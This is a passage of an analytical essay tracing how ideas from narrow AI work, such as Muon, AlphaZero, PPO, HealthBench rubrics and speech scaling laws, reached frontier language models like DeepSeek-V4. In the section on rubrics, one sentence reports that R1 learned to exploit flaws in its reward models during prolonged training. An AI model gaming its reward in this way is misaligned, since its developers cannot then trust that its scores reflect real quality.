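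This is the strongest case of a design that owes something to health data and ended up close to the frontier. However, Gu and colleagues would probably have arrived at S4 without the hospital data, because hospital signals were one test among several and raw speech poses the same problem of very long sequences. Other groups were also looking for attention that needed less computation, and a version with a fixed-size memory had appeared in 2020. I would therefore put the delay in the formula for counterfactual effect close to zero for the medical part of the work.

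### Muon, from speed contests

An optimiser is the rule that sets how much each weight changes at each training step. For years the usual choice was AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, based on that weight's history. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole table of weights together.

Any table M of proposed weight changes splits into independent directions, each with a strength: M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly moves the weights along those few. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so the update becomes UVᵀ and the weak directions count as much as the strong ones.

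Splitting M exactly would take too long at every step, so Muon repeats a cheap formula that pushes each strength s towards 1. One version is

s → 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵.

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two, but very small strengths need more rounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 language models, describes ten rounds. The first eight use larger coefficients that more than triple a very small strength each round, and the last two use the formula above.

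Keller Jordan and colleagues developed the optimiser Muon in 2024 for public speed contests. In one, entrants train a network to recognise tiny photographs with 94% accuracy, and Muon helped cut the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single chip. In another, they train a small language model with about 124 million parameters until its error falls to a set level, and Muon made the record run about 1.35 times as fast.

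It was unclear whether Muon, a trick for a three-second training run, would work on a frontier-sized one. Moonshot tested it on larger models in early 2025 and found that it needed weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights) and some rescaling. Seven months after Jordan's full write-up, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times the size of the contest model, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified Muon. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights in DeepSeek-V4 and kept AdamW for some smaller parts.

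Muon needed another change to train image generators. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* found that its models' weights kept growing without weight decay, and that weight decay only partly stopped this. The paper instead uses a variant of Muon that fixes the size of both the weights and the updates.

Muon came from contest work on small tasks that needed little compute, but half of that work was already language modelling, and the entrants were trying to speed up training in general. A protein lab could run the same kind of contest, and nothing about proteins would prevent the winning optimiser from being used to train a language model.

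### Where one model's parts came from

Looking only at famous designs that moved from narrow tasks into general models exaggerates how common such moves are. Tracing all the main parts of one strong model is fairer. DeepSeek-V4 suits this because DeepSeek describes its design in detail and credits many of its sources. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek judged it three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, listed a later version, V4.1 Flash, among the strongest models with published weights.

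The table lists 18 ingredients of the design and its training. Where DeepSeek credits a recent version of an idea, the table cites an earlier paper instead.

| Ingredient | What it does | First task | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets tokens draw on one another through attention | Translation | 2017 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many sub-networks | Recognising spoken vowels | 1991 |
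| Hash routing | Picks those sub-networks by a fixed rule | Dialogue and general text | 2021 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict beyond the next token | Writing summaries and questions | 2020 |
| Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output, so deep networks can learn | Classifying photographs | 2015 |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Widen those connections and keep them stable | Language models | 2026 |
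| Sparse attention, as used by DeepSeek | Attends only to the most relevant earlier text | Language models | 2025 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing keys | Translation | 2019 |
| Rotary position embedding | Tells the model how far apart tokens are | Language understanding and translation | 2021 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size | Mainly translation | 2019 |
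| SwiGLU | Lets one signal switch another up or down | General text tasks | 2020 |
| Attention sink | Lets a token attend to almost nothing | Very long streams of text | 2023 |
| AdamW | Adjusts each weight separately | Classifying photographs | 2017 |
| Muon | Adjusts whole tables of weights | Tiny photographs and a small language model | 2024 |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the training steps along a smooth curve | Classifying photographs | 2016 |
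| Quantisation-aware training | Prepares a model to run on less precise numbers | Recognising images on phones | 2017 |
| GRPO | Rewards answers that beat the model's other attempts | Mathematics with a language model | 2024 |
| On-policy distillation | Teaches a model by correcting its own output | Following written instructions | 2023 |

Twelve of the 18 began in work on language, four in work on photographs, one in work on speech, and one, Muon, in work on both photographs and language. None began in work on proteins, weather, materials or medicine.

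The cosine schedule comes closest to being an exception. Loshchilov and Hutter, who introduced it in 2016, worked mainly with photographs but also tested it on recordings of brain activity, from which the network had to identify which hand or foot a person was moving. The brain recordings probably made little difference, since the photographs came first and gave the clearest results.

Narrow tasks as a whole contributed far more ingredients than science did. Nine of them, all from 2020 or earlier, began in narrow work such as translating sentences or classifying photographs, and Muon partly did. Apart from Muon, everything newer came from work on language models. This makes sense, because developers can now test a new idea directly on the kind of model they want to improve.

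A count like this depends on how far back one goes. Mixture of experts would move from speech to language if it were credited to the recent language model that DeepSeek cites instead of the vowel experiments of Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. Going much further back would bring in other sciences, since the first artificial neural networks were models of nerve cells. Muon's repeated formula and one step of the hyper-connections come from older mathematics unrelated to AI. The first group to publish an idea may not be its only source, because several groups often work on the same one.

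The sample is also small. If each ingredient had an independent 15% chance of starting in science or medicine, a list of 18 would still contain none from those fields about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The count therefore rules out a large contribution to this model's design but not a modest one. It also doesn't measure how much each ingredient matters, and the transformer surely matters more than hash routing.

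Closed models may use different methods. On Artificial Analysis's October index, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Some of that gap could come from methods that Anthropic and others have never published, although data and computing power could also explain it.

The count would be slightly different for Kimi K3, because its attention is descended from state-space models. Most of its other changes have more familiar origins. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* traces its compressed mixture of experts to the technique used in Nemotron 3 Ultra. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the remaining 24 attention layers with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Companies that publish their designs are copying each other within a year or so, and an idea from biology has to compete with those designs.

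### Which designs cross

In most of these cases, an idea passed easily into general models if it applied to sequences or training in general, and stayed in its own field if it contained facts about one subject. AlphaFold's triangle updates stayed in biology because distances in a protein satisfy the triangle inequality and relationships between words don't. Muon passed into general models because it works on tables of weights, whatever the network is for.

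U-Net complicates this because its design does include assumptions about its subject, namely that each output pixel matches an input pixel and that neighbouring pixels are related. Both assumptions hold for photographs as well as images of cells, so a design's origin in biology matters less than whether its assumptions hold for the new data.

Language models contain such assumptions too. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the latest 128 tokens in full detail, because recent text usually matters most, and compresses older text by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. GraphCast's mesh similarly combines fine connections nearby with coarser ones over long distances. There is no sign that DeepSeek got the idea from weather forecasting, but the principle is much the same, so GraphCast's design is only partly specific to weather.

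S4 is a better counterexample. Its mathematics treats the input as samples of a continuous signal, which describes a heartbeat but not a sentence. In 2021, the explanation would have predicted that S4 would stay limited to sensor data and sound. S4 did struggle with language at first, and researchers found that it was bad at recalling a particular earlier word, but Mamba fixed much of this in 2023. A mismatch with the new data can delay a design's move into general models without preventing it if the benefit is large enough, as it is for processing long text with less computation.

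Convolution is an older example. A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima took this idea from studies of the visual system and used it in a network for recognising characters around 1980. Researchers later applied convolution to speech and text, and Raschka lists short convolutions among the parts of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter language model.

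There is also a risk of circular reasoning, since an idea looks general once it has passed into general models. Many ideas that looked general beforehand were never widely adopted. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed more than a hundred optimisers for neural networks, and when they compared 15 popular ones, none clearly beat the rest across tasks. Even a general idea passes into general models only if somebody with a lot of computing power tries it at scale, as Moonshot did with Muon. An academic biology lab that publishes a new optimiser can't make that happen.

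Like SimpleFold, other models have replaced specialised designs with plainer ones. Image generators moved from U-Net to transformers, and Kimi K3 drops the rotary position embedding that most recent language models use. If this continues, domain models will become more like language models, and ideas will pass between them more easily.

Genome research is a likely source of designs for general models. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, can take in a million letters of DNA at once, and frontier developers also want to process a million tokens with little compute. So far, ideas have mostly moved from language models to genomics. Hyena, the design that Evo 2's architecture grew out of, appeared in early 2023 as a less compute-intensive substitute for attention in language models, and researchers applied it to DNA a few months later.

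## Training methods from games, proofs and medical grading

General AI can also adopt training methods from narrow fields, and these methods often require fewer assumptions about the data than network designs do. The best documented route from a harmless domain to frontier models begins with board games.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016. It had learned first from games between human experts and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without the human games, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training as a loop:

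1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. The program searches ahead by playing out many simulated continuations. It prefers moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has rarely tried. Each move ends up with a share π of the visits.
3. Once the game has ended with result z, training brings v closer to z and p closer to π.

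Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training reduces

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a)·log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. Suppose the network gives a move 10% and the search spends 60% of its visits there. Training raises the 10%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The search is usually a little better than the network alone, which means the network always has something to learn from, even when no human knows the right move.

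DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its networks. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a chess network cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Each network is therefore very narrow, but the method works for any game with exact rules and a clear result.

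### Proofs as a game

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's algorithm to mathematics by coupling it with a pretrained language model. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A step in a Lean proof is like a move in a game, and a complete proof that Lean accepts is like a win.

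People have written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into it from ordinary language. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every success, which prepared it for harder problems. It continued training during the Olympiad on variations of the contest problems.

The Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their 28 points were worth a silver medal, one point short of gold. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

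AlphaProof is partly a case of general AI helping specialized AI, because it needed one general language model to suggest proof steps and another, Gemini, to supply the practice problems.

### Gemini Deep Think

A year later, a general model did better. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model spends longer on hard problems, scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked entirely in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. They credit "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them, and new reinforcement learning techniques that use theorem-proving data. They also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general tips.

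It is unclear how much of this came from AlphaProof. Four people whom DeepMind credited for AlphaProof also worked on the 2025 model, including Lockhart and Aja Huang, an author of the original AlphaGo paper. But in 2024 DeepMind also tested a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language. Thang Luong led that work and then the 2025 effort, so the 2025 model seems to have drawn more on that system than on AlphaProof. Luong and Lockhart describe AlphaProof as a formal system that DeepMind was still developing alongside Gemini.

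Hassabis describes Deep Think differently in the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He says it translates each problem into a formal language and then works on the proof until it is verifiably correct, which would make it very similar to AlphaProof. This contradicts what the system's builders wrote at the time, and their account is probably the right one.

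Hassabis made his most direct claim about AlphaGo's influence in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a March 2026 article for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match. He wrote that Google's newest versions of Gemini "use some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero", but didn't name the techniques or give any figure for how much they help. They could be as specific as a search guided by a value estimate, or as general as rewarding success and trying several lines of thought. Because the article marks an anniversary, it may also be generous about AlphaGo's legacy. Hassabis expects that combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning "will prove to be critical", which suggests that much of that work was still to come.

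The techniques, whatever they were, spread quickly. By September 2025 a lighter version of Deep Think was available to paying users of the Gemini app (Breuer, 2025). That month Gemini, a general model, also reached gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals. Lin and Cheng (2025) say this result builds directly on the Olympiad work in school mathematics, which was only two months old.

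### Strong reasoning without tree search

OpenAI's and DeepMind's models both scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, on the same five problems (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepMind built AlphaZero, so it should have had a head start if AlphaZero's search had been the key to reasoning.

OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek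 had not shown it examples of this.

DeepSeek had tried AlphaZero's approach as well. It had a model break its answers into steps and ran a tree search over them, with a second model estimating how promising each partial answer was. It then trained both models on the answers that the search found. This failed to scale up for two reasons:

- There are far too many possible continuations. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then got stuck on mediocre answers.
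- A partial answer is hard to score, so the second model gave poor guidance and the first could not keep improving.

AlphaProof avoids some of this trouble because Lean rejects an invalid step immediately. DeepSeek cautions that its failure with tree search doesn't rule the approach out, and found that search can still improve a trained model's answers. Other researchers have kept trying to use tree search in training, as in *DeepSearch* (2025). But tree search is not among the 18 ingredients of DeepSeek-V4.

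AlphaGo may also have influenced these models more broadly. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could do better without human examples. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of copying human-written solutions when it trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that those solutions would limit what the model could discover. The name looks like a reference to AlphaGo Zero. Similarly, in 2023 OpenAI hired Noam Brown, who had built superhuman poker programs and wanted to make their methods general.

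AlphaZero's particular algorithm therefore scores low in the formula for counterfactual effect, because two leading developers reached strong reasoning without any known use of it. Only an undisclosed contribution to Gemini would raise that score. The broader lesson, that a model can go beyond its human examples by practising on problems with checkable answers, has a high chance of use. It is much harder to estimate how long developers of general AI would have taken to learn it without games.

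### PPO, from simulated robots to chat models

DeepSeek's training method also owes something to games in a separate way. Its algorithm, GRPO, simplifies PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on seven simulated robot tasks and 49 Atari games. They worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Alec Radford, was the lead author of the first GPT paper a year later.

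Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Collecting experience takes time, so developers want to learn from each batch several times over, but then the changes pile up and can ruin the model. PPO limits them. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A, the advantage, be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises

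min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip holds r between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If an action turned out well, the model gains by making it up to 20% more likely, and gains nothing more by going further.

On the robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues used a scale on which random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random, while training with a limit of ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The Atari results were less clear. PPO, whose main appeal was its simplicity, learned fastest on 30 of the 49 games, but ACER, a more complicated rival, finished ahead on 28.

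The action in PPO's formula can also be the next token in a reply, because the formula isn't specific to robots or games. OpenAI used PPO with people's ratings as the reward to train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and other developers of chat models also adopted PPO.

PPO normally needs a second network to predict how well things should go. GRPO gets rid of it by comparing each attempt with the others:

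Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R,

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. GRPO keeps PPO's limit, but DeepSeek loosened it greatly. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1 it set ε to 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. A tighter limit had made the model worse.

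PPO by itself probably saved general AI little time. It was a simpler version of an earlier method, TRPO, and the basic idea of reinforcing whatever worked was already in use in the early 1990s. But work on games and simulated robots as a whole probably mattered a good deal, because researchers learned there how to train neural networks by trial and reward. This is weaker evidence about medicine or materials, since researchers chose games as a test bed for general methods, much as language researchers used translation.

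### HealthBench and its checklists

Hassabis told Manyika that problems suited to today's AI have, among other things, a clear objective, such as winning a game. A patient's question about chest pain doesn't have one, since a good reply may need to be accurate, urgent and easy to understand.

OpenAI launched HealthBench in May 2025 to test how language models handle health questions. It worked with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The test has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote 48,562 grading criteria, about ten for each conversation.

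A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty for something harmful. TechRound reported that a grader based on GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. In an invented example, a reply earns 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for recommending a wrong dose of aspirin. A reply that recommends the ambulance and the wrong dose but doesn't ask when the pain began gets 2 of the 15 possible points, or 13%.

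A list of weighted criteria like this is called a rubric. HealthBench tests general models, not domain models, but it could still produce spillover if rubrics written for medicine gave developers a better way to train chatbots on other tasks.

### Rubrics as rewards

Two months after HealthBench came out, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In the simplest version of their method, a language model acts as judge and decides whether a reply meets each criterion j. The reward is

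Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, this becomes the kind of reward that DeepSeek used for mathematics.

One of their practice questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 units over the first four hours. The rubric gives the most weight to using the formula and to the safe dose, and somewhat less to explaining why the full dose would be wrong. Checking only the final number would miss that explanation.

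Gunjal and colleagues prepared about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, mostly in chemistry and physics. They used GRPO to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The best version outperformed one trained with a judge that only marked each reply from 1 to 10, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Another experiment used part of HealthBench itself for training and 1,000 other conversations for testing. In every row of the table except the first, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on a judge's scores.

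| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A good reference answer with no rubric raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%, which was much of the gain. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics an AI model wrote from a reference answer. The method therefore needed expert knowledge, but not tens of thousands of criteria written by doctors.

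These experiments tested the medical training on medicine and the science training on science, so they show that the method works in both fields, but not that learning from medical rubrics makes a model better at anything else.

### Was medicine first?

Rubric rewards are older than HealthBench. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a language model that graded replies against a human-written rubric to provide an extra reward during safety training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) developed this into yes-or-no checks, such as whether a reply criticises the user for asking. Gunjal and colleagues also cite checklist methods for safety, instruction following and creative writing.

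Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) give a similar history in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They place HealthBench after several years of work on explicit criteria, alongside other tests of expert reasoning. Rubrics then spread as rewards in 2025 and 2026, as developers looked for ways to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Medicine was one of several expert fields where researchers first tried the method.

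General models were already adopting rubrics by then. In July 2025, the same month as *Rubrics as Rewards*, Moonshot described training Kimi K2 partly by having the model judge its own replies against rubrics. DeepSeek had used learned reward models to train R1 on open-ended requests, and found that using them for too long encouraged R1 to exploit their flaws. By the end of 2025 it was training V3.2 on such requests with a separate rubric for each one. Closed developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they now use rubrics.

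The method is also cheap to try in other fields. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts and about $12 of judging by a Gemini model. The number of replies with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, although they reported the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the gain.

HealthBench is still useful for general work on rubrics. In October 2026, researchers tested *Rubricon* (2026), a tool that writes rubrics automatically, by using it to train a general model and scoring the model against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. But other rubric tests existed by then, including WildBench, which uses ordinary chatbot requests, and PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce AI research. Without HealthBench, general AI would probably have had rubric rewards at most a few months later.

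## What narrow tasks taught about scale

A developer has to decide how large to make a model and how much data and compute to use in training it. The rules for these decisions come partly from work on speech recognition, a narrow task.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. Usually the error falls as a power of whatever is growing. For training compute C,

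L = A × C^(−α),

where L is the error on data the model has not seen, A is a constant, and α sets how steeply the error falls. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. Going from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP takes three such steps and removes about 29% of the error.

Because α stays nearly constant over a wide range of sizes, a developer can fit the formula to cheap training runs and use it to predict the average error of an expensive one. The formula does not predict when a model will learn to add or write code.

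### From speech to everything else

Dario Amodei began his AI career in Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, which wanted to build the best speech recogniser possible. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei recalled trying the simplest experiments, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data. The results improved very consistently, which he took to be a fact about speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in robotics and in Dota, a video game that OpenAI's programs learned to play.

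By 2017 Amodei had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in early 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*. The hypothesis was that clever methods matter little compared with a few things such as raw compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that still works at any scale. He had AlphaGo and robots in mind as well as language models.

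People tend to overstate their own foresight when they look back, but a publication supports the recollection about speech. In 2016 Amodei and his Baidu colleagues trained Deep Speech 2, a model with 68 million parameters, on increasing amounts of recorded speech, and its error rate fell as a power law.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), also at Baidu, then measured the effect on purpose in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained leading models for four tasks on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time. The table shows the effect of more data, calculated from their exponents.

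| Task | Exponent for data | Drop in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |

The same kind of curve fits all four rows, but the rows measure error in different ways, so they don't show that language is thousands of times harder than speech. Hestness and colleagues found that a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two very different speech networks had the same exponent, as did two different kinds of word model. The team concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the better one to remain better on large ones.

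Other researchers had found such curves before Baidu did. Banko and Brill published one for a language task in 2001, and in 2015 Cho and colleagues found one in medical imaging while working out how many CT scans a network needs for training. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) credits the Baidu team with a "strikingly consistent" power law, but points out that it gave no way to predict the error of a particular model.

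Some early experience with very large training runs came from games. Rahman, Owen and You found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) that the first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were both built to play Go and date from 2017. Each used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. No language model reached that scale until 2020.

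In the formula for counterfactual effect, the lesson about scale has a chance of use close to one and a large share of later progress. The delay is harder to judge. Language researchers had the 2001 curve, and the Baidu team measured language in the same paper as speech, so researchers would soon have noticed the pattern anyway. Confidence in the pattern was rarer. Amodei told Dwarkesh Podcast that even in 2019 he had put the odds at about 50%, and he told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2, a language model from that year, was what convinced him. To use invented numbers, if the narrow work brought the bet on scale forward by six months and scale accounts for a third of progress, the effect is two months, much more than is plausible for any part of AlphaFold. Medicine gets little of the credit, since Amodei's account doesn't mention the 2015 work on CT scans.

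### The language laws and their correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others, mostly at OpenAI, supplied the missing prediction for transformers. It gives separate power laws for the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C, along with a formula that combines them. For a transformer the three are tied together by a rule of thumb,

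C ≈ 6 × N × D,

so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more data, but not both. Kaplan's team found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With ten times the budget, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large and give it only 1.9 times the data.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this split was wrong. Their evidence included two models that cost almost the same to train, as the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) show:

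| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla performed better than Gopher, a language model four times its size. The power law still held, but model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. This correction changed how developers trained their next models, and it came entirely from work on language.

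GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Until then each GPT had been roughly a hundred times as large as the one before, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute models use, predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI seems to have done so. According to New York Times figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI Loops 101*, GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, about 50 million times as many as the first GPT.

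Size is still only one factor. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A reply points out that the strongest models may have used more. Even so, frontier developers are evidently getting more from each operation than they did a few years ago, which in the formula means a smaller A.

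Reinforcement learning now seems to follow a similar pattern. Amodei says that scores on many tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. But his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, noted that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law like those for pretraining.

### Proteins and DNA

Protein language models are trained much like text models. Meta's ESM models learn by restoring hidden amino acids, much as BERT learned by restoring hidden words. The largest version of ESM-2, from 2022, has 15 billion parameters. Alex Rives, who led the work at Meta, later founded EvoScale, where Shafkat, Gong and colleagues (2024) presented ESM3, a model that handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. According to the introduction to a 2026 interview with Rives, Latent Space's *ESM*, the models learned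 facts about structure that nobody had taught them, and this ability grew predictably with compute.

Researchers disagree about the best size for protein language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that their error closely follows a power law and that they still look undertrained well past the point where an ordinary language model would have had enough training. It concludes that the models should be larger. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using methods adapted from language modelling, they trained a model with only 35 million parameters in a single pass over a reduced dataset. It predicted amino acids about as well as ESM-2, which is some 430 times as large.

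A small model that predicts amino acids as well as a large one may still be less useful for other tasks, such as predicting structure, so this result doesn't prove that the large models were a waste. But Rives's group has since moved to a smaller size. ESMC-6B, the language model used in its new structure predictor ESMFold2, has 6 billion parameters. *Biological Molecules as Language* describes ESMFold2 as a version of AlphaFold 3's design refined with insights from large language models, so here general AI helped AI for science.

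Some efficiency gains have nothing to do with size. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 took about 10^21 FLOP to train, a sixth of what the older ProtBERT took, and attributes the reduction to better data and training recipes. Developers of general AI had already learned this from their own models.

Fitting scaling laws is now routine. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fits L = A × C^(−α) to six training runs for each of three ways of splitting proteins into tokens. Its compute totals leave out the compute used to learn the tokens, which makes the two learned versions look better than they should.

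The main scaling study for DNA was part of the development of Evo, the smaller predecessor of Evo 2. The team trained about 300 models of four designs with different amounts of compute, and the plain transformer had the highest error at every level. Evo therefore used a mixture of attention and Hyena layers, and Evo 2 uses a later version of it. Hyena came from language modelling, so the study tested which of the language researchers' designs suited DNA. The result is useful to biologists, but a frontier developer learns little about text from it.

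### Weather

The most thorough weather study is *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), for which Yu, Huang and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained versions of five models on the same historical weather data, using over 430,000 GPU hours. Error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents from 0.34 to 0.51. GraphCast's exponent was 0.36. Aurora, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, had the highest, and ten times the data cut its error to less than a third.

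That is not comparable to the curve for language, although it looks far steeper. Yu and colleagues measure squared error, so a score 3.2 times lower means the typical error is only about 1.8 times smaller.

They also found that, for a fixed computing budget, training a smaller model for longer was usually better than training a larger one briefly. Hoffmann's team had reported a similar result for language models four years earlier.

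Their new finding is that, at equal size, wide networks with few layers beat narrow ones with many. Both GraphCast and a rival called SFNO did well with a single layer. Kaplan's team had found that shape made little difference to language models. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting weather six hours ahead is close to a linear problem, which needs many numbers but few successive steps. If so, the finding is specific to short forecasts and gives no reason to build shallower language models.

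Other weather researchers have moved closer to the approach used to scale language models. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) uses a deliberately simple transformer to look for the best mix of model size and data, which earlier weather studies had not found. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) also takes Kaplan's work and the Chinchilla correction as its background. Weather research is therefore several years behind language modelling on this question.

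### A result from a board game

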